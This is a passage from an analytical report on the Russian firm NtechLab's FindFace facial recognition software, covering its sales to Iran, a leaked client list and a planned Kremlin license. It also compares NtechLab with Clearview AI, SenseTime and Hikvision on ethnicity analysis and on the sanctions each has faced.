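| August 2021 | BPO and Samaneh Gostar Amin | Nearly 9 billion rials (€180,000) | Live recognition on 200 cameras |
| Between 2020 and 2022 | City of Mashhad | 3 billion rials (€65,000) | A license with no time limit |

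BPO is one of Iran's largest suppliers of electronic equipment and, according to Abdelilah and Métézeau, a front for confidential state purchases. The 2021 contract bears the stamps of two buyers, BPO and Samaneh Gostar Amin, but the same signature for both. Samaneh Gostar Amin held shares in a subsidiary of a company that provided IT services to the IRGC and to the ministries of defense and intelligence. An internal Kama document confirms that the IRGC and the intelligence ministry used the software.

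The Iranian contract covers live face recognition on only 200 cameras, enough for a few busy metro stations, while Moscow says it has had 105,000 connected since 2020. The license for recorded video may matter more, because the software works on any footage the authorities can get, including videos that protesters post themselves. According to the contract, it can identify 100 million faces, more than the population of Iran, in under three seconds, and has no built-in upper limit. Officers could therefore film a crowd and make arrests later, as Moscow's police did in 2021. FindFace's "interaction tracking" function also lists the people seen with a given person, so police can use one identified protester to find others.

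Some evidence suggests that the software, or something like it, ran in public places. Promotional videos from 2021 show it working on footage from a Tehran metro station, circling each face and estimating the person's age, sex and emotion. In December 2023 a journalist in Mashhad posted a photograph of a metro control screen showing passengers' faces, ages and sexes, and asked the city to explain its purpose. The screen was probably running FindFace, since Mashhad had bought a license and the display resembles the one in the videos, but other programs make the same estimates.

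No document shows that Iran used FindFace in the crackdown of January 2026. Nima Fatemi, a security researcher who read the leaked papers, told Abdelilah and Métézeau, "I assume that it was operational during this period", and they write that nobody can verify this on the ground. The assumption is reasonable, because agencies that owned the software faced huge protests, but it doesn't show how many people the software identified. Early estimates put the dead at more than 30,000 in two days, but troops can fire into a crowd without facial recognition, which was more likely used to find people afterward. The Insider's *Investigation finds Iran secretly acquired the Russian facial recognition system FindFace* says outright that the regime is using the system. That is fair for the two agencies in the Kama document, but nobody has traced an individual arrest to the software.

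NtechLab chose to license an Iranian partner, but the resale contracts don't show what share of the price it received or whether it knew who the final buyers were. In 2020, a year after the Rasadco deal, its co-founder Artem Kukharenko told TechCrunch that the firm vetted its partners and knew "they will not use our technology for bad purposes" (Henni, 2022, *Western tech majors have tested or used controversial Russian face recognition technology*). NtechLab did not answer Forbidden Stories' questions, and its website does not mention Iran.

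The index's method, which relies on public sources, will miss a sale that both sides hide, and sellers have the most reason to hide sales to the most repressive buyers. It would be unfair to call this an error in the index, since the first known resale came more than a year after publication. The 2022 update used the same kind of sources, so it could hardly have caught the resale either.

### The leaked client list

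The Carnegie index may understate NtechLab's reach, but the client list that Business Insider obtained in 2022 overstates it. An anonymous source gave the publication the names of about 1,100 FindFace license holders in some 60 countries. Henni reports that they included Interpol, the Brazilian police, the Royal Thai Army and Russia's Federal Security Service, as well as Western companies such as Intel, Dell and SpaceX.

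Many of the license holders had only tried the software. Philip Morris, which ID Tech says was testing age estimation, chose another supplier. Two other firms confirmed they had stopped after a trial, and Intel and Nokia denied ever using FindFace. Biometric Update's *Leak reveals Western companies with face biometrics licenses from Russia's NtechLab* reports that some license holders were competitors doing market research and others were resellers. An NtechLab spokesperson said the company had roughly 300 active clients in 20 countries. Even if all 300 were on the list, they would make up about a quarter of it.

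NtechLab had an obvious interest in playing down an embarrassing leak. It gave higher numbers in its marketing, and so did Rostec, the state corporation that invested in it. *Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a leak from the Russian presidential administration that included a Rostec memo.

| Source of the figure | Countries | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AIGS Index, 2019 | 1 | Public evidence of NtechLab as a supplier of state surveillance |
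| NtechLab's marketing, 2021 | More than 30 | Places where the software operated |
| Leaked client list, 2022 | About 60 | License holders, including trials |
| NtechLab's spokesperson, 2022 | 20 | Active clients |
| Rostec's memo, on 2022 | 36 | Projects |
| NtechLab, 2026 | 34 | Sales to "major customers" |

Only the index's figure is limited to surveillance by governments. One of NtechLab's projects was at a water park in Latvia, where the software identified guests in photographs so they could get pictures of themselves on the slides. A count of countries that includes such a customer is evidence of commercial success, but not much evidence of repression.

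The police and military names on the list are weaker evidence than the Iranian contracts. The 2019 index lists Axis, Dahua and IBM for Brazil, and Huawei, Megvii, Panasonic and ZTE for Thailand, but doesn't list NtechLab for either. Either the index missed NtechLab in both countries or the Brazilian police and the Thai army never got beyond a trial. Biometric Update reported in 2022 that NtechLab was only then entering the Thai market, which makes a trial or a very recent sale more likely in Thailand.

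Qatar is another possible gap. Rostec claims in its memo that the system was used at the 2022 World Cup there, and Carlson and colleagues report that it ran on more cameras than at the 2018 tournament in Russia. FIFA's head of security neither confirmed nor denied this when asked, and said the host country's authorities were responsible for security.

### The Kremlin's planned license

The same leak names NtechLab and contains the clearest link between the company and a political purpose. In budget papers, the part of the presidential administration that handles domestic politics set aside at least 11.2 billion rubles (about €111 million) for 2024 to 2026. The money was for a platform in the administration's own data center to collect and analyze video from around the country. Its stated aims were to spot threats "in the field of internal policy" and check individuals for "destructive and/or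 disloyal behavior". The papers also budget more than 80 million rubles a year for a special NtechLab software license.

Over three years the license would cost about 240 million rubles, or 2 percent of the plan's total. The rest would presumably go mostly to servers, data links and other software. One year's fee would equal about 5 percent of NtechLab's revenue in 2024.

The papers are evidence that the administration intended to buy the license and finish the platform, but they don't show that it did either. The latest is from December 2023, before the spending was due to begin. Still, the papers weaken the company's claim to be a neutral supplier. Mikhail Ivanov's statement that the government does not ask the firm to analyze protest crowds may well be true, because an administration with its own license could do the analysis itself.

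### Does Russia export a model of control?

Russian companies sell surveillance technology abroad, but it is less clear that the Russian state promotes a system of control for other governments to copy. Global Voices' *Iran's digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026) argues that Russians also helped Iran build its internet controls, so FindFace may be one of several Russian products there. But Rostec complains in its memo that "there is not enough support at the government level" to promote its program in friendly countries. As a state corporation lobbying for money, Rostec has reason to exaggerate, but its complaint would make little sense if the Kremlin were already running a large export campaign. NtechLab's shareholders in 2024 also included Saudi and Abu Dhabi investment funds, and some of its foreign growth may be ordinary business.

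Scholars have studied China much more closely. Brookings (2022), another American think tank, called China arguably the leading exporter of comprehensive AI surveillance systems and listed NtechLab among the Russian vendors. The economists who checked Feldstein's bibliography used it to start a much larger database. They searched the websites and press coverage of every firm he named, then added other surveillance firms from a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China had 250 of them and the United States 215.

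Beraja and colleagues tested whether China favored undemocratic buyers by comparing its AI exports with its exports of other advanced technology, such as robotics. The comparison accounts for countries that might buy Chinese cameras simply because they buy all kinds of advanced technology from China. After that adjustment, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but their purchases did not rise beforehand.

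The evidence on what happened to the buyers is weaker. Of the 21 undemocratic countries that imported the most Chinese AI in times of unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With numbers that small, the difference could easily be chance. The study suggests that a government that is becoming more repressive may both buy cameras and rig elections, without the cameras causing the rigging. Elections also deteriorated in countries that bought American AI during unrest, though that estimate is less certain. Like the index, the database can miss unpublicized deals because it relies on published ones. Its compilers note that firms issue press releases even about sales to governments with poor reputations, but NtechLab did not do so for Iran.

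*AI-tocracy*, an earlier study by the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), asked whether facial recognition reduces protest within China. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it seem to cause unrest. To avoid this problem, the economists used weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside police control. They compared how much unrest protest-favouring weather produced in different prefectures and found less where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other government agencies had no such effect, which suggests that the result did not simply come from prosperous places buying more technology. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog.

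The study also found that two years after a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary commercial customers, and was three times as likely to begin exporting. NtechLab's history looks similar. It supplied a police system in Moscow, showcased its technology at the World Cup and then sold abroad. But a single company's history can't show that the police work caused the exports, and NtechLab's algorithm had won international attention before Moscow connected its first cameras.

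The estimated effect on protest may reflect several changes in policing, not just facial recognition. Chinese police who bought facial recognition after unrest also bought better cameras, and may have changed their tactics in other ways. The comparison with other agencies' AI doesn't rule this out. Even so, the estimate is much stronger evidence of deterrence than anyone has produced for Russia.

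Two researchers at the European University at St. Petersburg compared camera locations in Moscow, Paris, Brussels and Edinburgh. The university reports that Moscow's cameras were more common near playgrounds. This fits the city's account that the system is meant for everyday safety, but cameras in residential courtyards can also show police when a protester comes home. The study does not estimate the cameras' effect on crime or protest.

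NtechLab's expansion might allow a better test. Its system reached dozens of new Russian regions between 2021 and 2023, so a researcher could compare how protests changed in regions that adopted it early and late, using the weather as was done in China. But most of that expansion coincided with the invasion of Ukraine, when new penalties for dissent made protest rare everywhere. If protests fell after the cameras arrived, it would be hard to tell whether the cameras or the fear of prison caused the decline.

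## How NtechLab compares with Clearview AI, SenseTime and Hikvision

Critics of facial recognition often name NtechLab together with the American company Clearview AI and the Chinese companies SenseTime and Hikvision. The four companies sell different products, and governments have used different laws against them.

| | NtechLab | Clearview AI | SenseTime | Hikvision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Matching software | Searches of its own photo collection | AI software, including face recognition | Cameras, some with face recognition built in |
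| Source of reference photographs | The customer | Websites and social media | The customer | The customer |
| Main buyers | Governments and companies, mostly in Russia | Police | Governments and companies, mostly in China | Governments, businesses and households worldwide |
| Ties to the state | Rostec bought a stake in 2018; present owners undisclosed | No known state owner | Founded privately, with shares sold in Hong Kong | A state-owned group is the largest shareholder |
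| Main legal measures | EU sanctions (2023), US Entity List (2024) | European fines of nearly €100 million, criminal complaint in Austria (2025) | US Entity List (2019), US investment ban (2021) | US Entity List (2019) |

The biggest practical difference is where the photographs come from. Software can name a stranger only if someone has stored a picture of that person with a name or a link attached. Russian police have passport files, so they need only the matching software. A police force without such files can buy both the photographs and the software from Clearview, and can also identify people from other countries.

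### Did FindFace come before Clearview?

NtechLab's FindFace app and Clearview AI's product both compared a photograph of a stranger with pictures that people had posted online. FindFace came first. NtechLab released it in 2016, and Clearview was founded in 2017, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. Even so, *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm*, by the video surveillance research firm IPVM, calls FindFace a "Clearview AI-like app".

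Neither NtechLab nor Clearview was the first to build this kind of facial recognition tool. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who brought Clearview to public attention in 2020, writes in her history of the company, *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023), that Google and Facebook had built similar tools and decided not to release them. NtechLab stands out because it made its tool available to the public.

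FindFace searched a single social network, VKontakte, so it could not find someone who had no profile picture there. Clearview collects images from across the web without asking permission (Fortune, 2024). Someone who has never used social media can still be in its collection if a friend, an employer or a newspaper posted a photograph of them.

Anyone could use FindFace, which made it easier for a stalker to identify a stranger. Clearview sells mainly to police, who can also arrest the people they identify. But Kashmir Hill recounts that investors and their friends used Clearview's app before the company limited it to law enforcement. One of them, the supermarket owner John Catsimatidis, used it to identify a man who was on a date with his daughter.

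Clearview's larger collection also contains more lookalikes. NtechLab told IPVM in 2021 that its algorithms made one false match in a billion comparisons. At that rate, one search of the 60 billion photographs Clearview now claims to hold would produce about 60 false matches. Clearview's error rate may be higher or lower, but police would need other evidence before treating a match from such a large collection as an identification.

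The resemblance between the two companies has faded since NtechLab closed its app in 2018.

### State ties and scale

Hikvision has the clearest tie to a government. Its largest shareholder is China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that also makes military electronics. SenseTime began as a private company. Rostec's known stake in NtechLab was only 12.5 percent, though IPVM says the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund, has also financed the firm.

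Ownership is a poor guide to how closely a company works with the police. Clearview has no known state owner, yet police are its main customers. The Chinese state owns part of Hikvision, but the company also sells cameras to shops and homeowners abroad.

Hikvision sells far more than NtechLab. Feldstein reported in 2022 that Hikvision and another Chinese company, Dahua, had nearly 40 percent of the world market for surveillance cameras. Most of those cameras don't need to identify anyone, whereas NtechLab's main product is designed to analyze people and objects in video. A city can also use the two together by running one company's software on the other's cameras.

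### Ethnicity analysis

Ethnicity analysis software sorts faces into a few ethnic categories. Unlike face recognition, it doesn't need a stored photograph of the person, so it can label everyone who passes a camera. NtechLab, SenseTime and Hikvision, whose software analyzes faces on city cameras, have all been accused of offering it, but the evidence differs for each company.

The evidence against Hikvision is the strongest because the company advertised minority recognition and later acknowledged it. In 2019 IPVM found a camera on Hikvision's website that could supposedly distinguish Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, from the Han majority. The description, quoted by Biometric Update, promised accuracy of at least 90 percent. Hikvision later told the Danish newspaper Politiken that it had "removed the function". According to IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims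 Canceled*, the company declined to clarify what had happened to Uyghur recognition in particular.

In a city with few Uyghurs, most of the people such a camera flagged would not be Uyghur, even if it were 90 percent accurate. Suppose that 1,000 people walk past and ten are Uyghur. The camera would flag nine of the ten, but also 99 of the other 990. Only one in twelve people flagged would be Uyghur, so police who acted on the alerts would mostly stop people from other groups, while still singling out nearly every Uyghur.

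Hikvision also offered ethnicity analysis in Europe. Tech Monitor reports that a brochure on Hikvision's website advertised "optional demographic profiling facial analysis algorithms", including race and ethnicity, in partnership with the British start-up FaiceTech. Hikvision said it had never sold the technology to British clients, and FaiceTech denied working directly with Hikvision.

The public evidence on SenseTime comes largely from the US Treasury. In December 2021 the Treasury said a SenseTime subsidiary had developed programs to determine ethnicity, particularly that of Uyghurs. It pointed to patent applications in which the subsidiary highlighted its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards or sunglasses, according to the South China Morning Post's *US sanctions Chinese AI firm SenseTime, Xinjiang officials, citing human rights abuses*. A patent application is good evidence of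 what a company wanted to protect, but it doesn't show that police used the invention. In its *Company Statement*, SenseTime calls the accusations "unfounded" and says it complied with the law.

NtechLab announced on its website that one of its next products would recognize a person's ethnicity, according to The Outline's *A new ‘ethnicity recognition’ tool is just automated racial profiling*. In 2021 IPVM found a "race" feature in NtechLab's guide for programmers who connect FindFace to other systems. NtechLab replied that such tools help to "avoid bias" and that it had never delivered ethnicity recognition to a customer.

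Developers need to check whether their software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others, but they can do this with labeled test photographs, without putting the feature in a guide for outside programmers. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the earlier announcement of a product. NtechLab may still be right that no customer received it. IPVM could not confirm that Russian police used the feature, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021), which investigated with IPVM, found no indication that the police had used any Russian firm's ethnicity software to target minorities.

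The other Russian firms' replies show that a company may have supplied ethnicity recognition even if it denies selling it. VisionLabs told IPVM that it had not sold any licenses for its race estimator. But AxxonSoft, which makes video surveillance software, said it had integrated engines from VisionLabs and Tevian that included ethnicity attributes. Both statements could be true if the function came with the engine and needed no separate license. Tevian admitted that it didn't know which of its partners used the function. The later report of "ethnicity recognition" on 50,000 cameras in St. Petersburg suggests that Russian authorities have since acquired it, but it doesn't show that NtechLab was the supplier.

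### Hikvision cameras in the occupied Palestinian territories

Human rights groups have made much the same criticism of surveillance outside Russia and China. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) examines Israeli facial recognition in Hebron and East Jerusalem. Amnesty's researchers interviewed residents, used former soldiers' testimony and walked through East Jerusalem recording the cameras they saw. They estimated one or two cameras every five meters. Several were made by Hikvision, and others carried brands of the Dutch company TKH Security.

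Israeli police run Mabat 2000, a camera network in Jerusalem's Old City that can recognize faces. Amnesty could not establish who supplied the recognition software or whether the Hikvision cameras fed into the system. Jerusalem's municipality said in 2020 that 100 of its 1,000 cameras were connected to servers that could analyze the data, so many cameras may only have recorded video. But Amnesty says many of the camera models it found can recognize faces without a central system. In Moscow, the software suppliers are known, but it is rarely clear whose algorithm found a protester.

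Moscow police stop people whose faces match a watch list, but Amnesty describes a checkpoint system in Hebron, called Red Wolf, under which soldiers can turn back a Palestinian whose face is not in the database, even if that person lives on the other side. A missed match can therefore keep a Hebron resident from getting home, whereas in Moscow it would let a wanted person pass unnoticed. Red Wolf's database contains only Palestinians. Amnesty argues that the system helps maintain apartheid, while Israel defends its restrictions on security grounds. Amnesty does not identify Red Wolf's supplier, so its findings about the system are not evidence against Hikvision.

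Hikvision did not answer Amnesty's questions. TKH said it had stopped doing business with its Israeli distributor in August 2019 and had no access to the devices or their data. NtechLab's managers make a similar defense, that the video streams and databases belong to the customer. Amnesty replies that the United Nations' principles on business and human rights require companies to check how buyers are likely to use their products, even when selling through a distributor. NtechLab's sale to an Iranian partner raises the same problem.

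### Sanctions, export controls and fines

The European Union sanctioned NtechLab on 20 July 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023) states that the company was sanctioned for working with Moscow's technology department, DIT, to develop the city's facial recognition system. The Council wrote that Moscow police used the system to detain journalists and opposition activists and to find men avoiding the draft for the war in Ukraine. It held NtechLab responsible for "technical or material support" for serious human rights violations, a charge that does not depend on tracing individual matches.

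The Council also listed DIT, the Moscow police, Tevian and Elektronnaya Moskva, a city company that organized tenders for the software. It gave almost identically worded reasons for listing NtechLab and Tevian. The regulation does not list VisionLabs, although the city had named it as a supplier. IPVM described VisionLabs in 2021 as headquartered in the Netherlands, but it is unclear whether that affected the decision.

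Gessant reports in *EU sanctions 18 individuals and five entities responsible for human rights violations* that the Council accused those responsible of using the technology for "mass arbitrary arrests". OVD-Info's counts suggest that facial recognition was likely used in hundreds of detentions, so "mass" is a strong word unless there were far more draft cases.

EU sanctions freeze a company's assets in the Union and bar EU citizens and companies from providing it with funds. They make it hard for a European customer to buy a FindFace license, but they do not stop Moscow from using the software. NtechLab's parent company was in Cyprus, an EU member, when the Council imposed the sanctions, and it completed its move to Russia less than two years later. The sanctions are a plausible reason for the move.

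The United States followed on 11 December 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added NtechLab and Tevian to its list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2024). The bureau called their products "integral to Russia's mass-surveillance apparatus" and said that the government used them to target peaceful protesters. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it acts against American security or foreign policy interests, a lower standard than proof in court. The committee that decides can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

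Exporters must now get a license to send NtechLab any item covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse. The requirement can apply to processors, servers and American software, but it does not stop NtechLab from selling FindFace abroad. It probably changed little in practice, because the US had already restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia after the 2022 invasion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had added Hikvision and SenseTime to the same list five years earlier. Its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names eight Chinese companies and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. It connects them to repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Muslim minorities. The rule gives one explanation for all eight companies, so it does not show what each supplied.

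The December 2021 investment ban went further against SenseTime, which was then preparing to raise $768 million by selling shares in Hong Kong. WilmerHale's *End-of-Year Sanctions Target Chinese Supply Chains and AI, Quantum Computing, and Biotechnology* (2021) explains that investment bans of this kind cover publicly traded shares and investments based on them. Such a ban can make it harder for a company to raise money, but it would have little effect on NtechLab, whose shares are not publicly traded.

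European regulators have used data protection law against Clearview because the company itself collects and stores people's photographs. NtechLab's customers hold the photographs it searches, so similar complaints would normally be about those customers. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* explains that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data of people in the Netherlands. The authority also warned Dutch companies that they are not allowed to use the service.

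Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). So far he seems right about enforcement. European fines against Clearview total nearly €100 million, and CADE reports that they remain unpaid. Clearview claimed to have more than 50 billion photographs when the Dutch authority announced its fine, and more than 60 billion thirteen months later.

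The Austrian privacy group noyb is therefore trying to hold Clearview AI's managers personally liable. In October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint that could even send them to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). A conviction could restrict their travel in Europe even if Clearview never paid a fine.

The EU's latest measures also concern surveillance suppliers, but not makers of facial recognition. On 13 July 2026, the EU sanctioned three manufacturers of equipment for Russia's SORM interception system (Eunews, 2026). It also sanctioned VK, whose social network FindFace once searched, and a related company over the surveillance functions of their messaging app, Max. The EU adopted these measures under a newer set of rules for Russia, which also restricts exports of equipment for internal repression and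 intercepting communications.

### Do democracies apply a double standard?

Democracies buy and sell many of the same tools. Feldstein found that American public agencies widely used facial recognition, including Clearview's. Investigate Europe's *Exporting Surveillance* (2026) describes how software from the Slovak company Innovatrics takes attendance at schools in Paraná, Brazil, processing up to a million children a day. Sweden's data protection authority had fined a school board for trying a similar system on 22 students. European privacy law and the EU's AI Act do not control what European companies sell outside the Union.

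Defenders of the sanctions usually argue that they punish particular uses of the technology. The EU and US decisions on NtechLab cite the pursuit of peaceful protesters, which is not comparable to taking school attendance. People in democracies can also challenge surveillance more effectively. French courts struck down facial recognition trials in schools, while Moscow's courts rejected Popova's lawsuits. Clearview's fines show that European regulators will act against an American company too.

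This defense justifies punishing NtechLab better than it justifies leaving other companies alone. The Entity List serves American foreign policy and covers only foreign organizations, so it could not hold Clearview, an American company, to the same standard. The EU's human rights sanctions can in principle apply to abuses anywhere, which makes omissions harder to justify. If supplying a system that police use against peaceful protesters is enough for a listing, officials should apply that test to suppliers in friendly countries too. Unequal enforcement gives other governments a reason to dismiss the sanctions as politics, although it does not make the case against NtechLab false.
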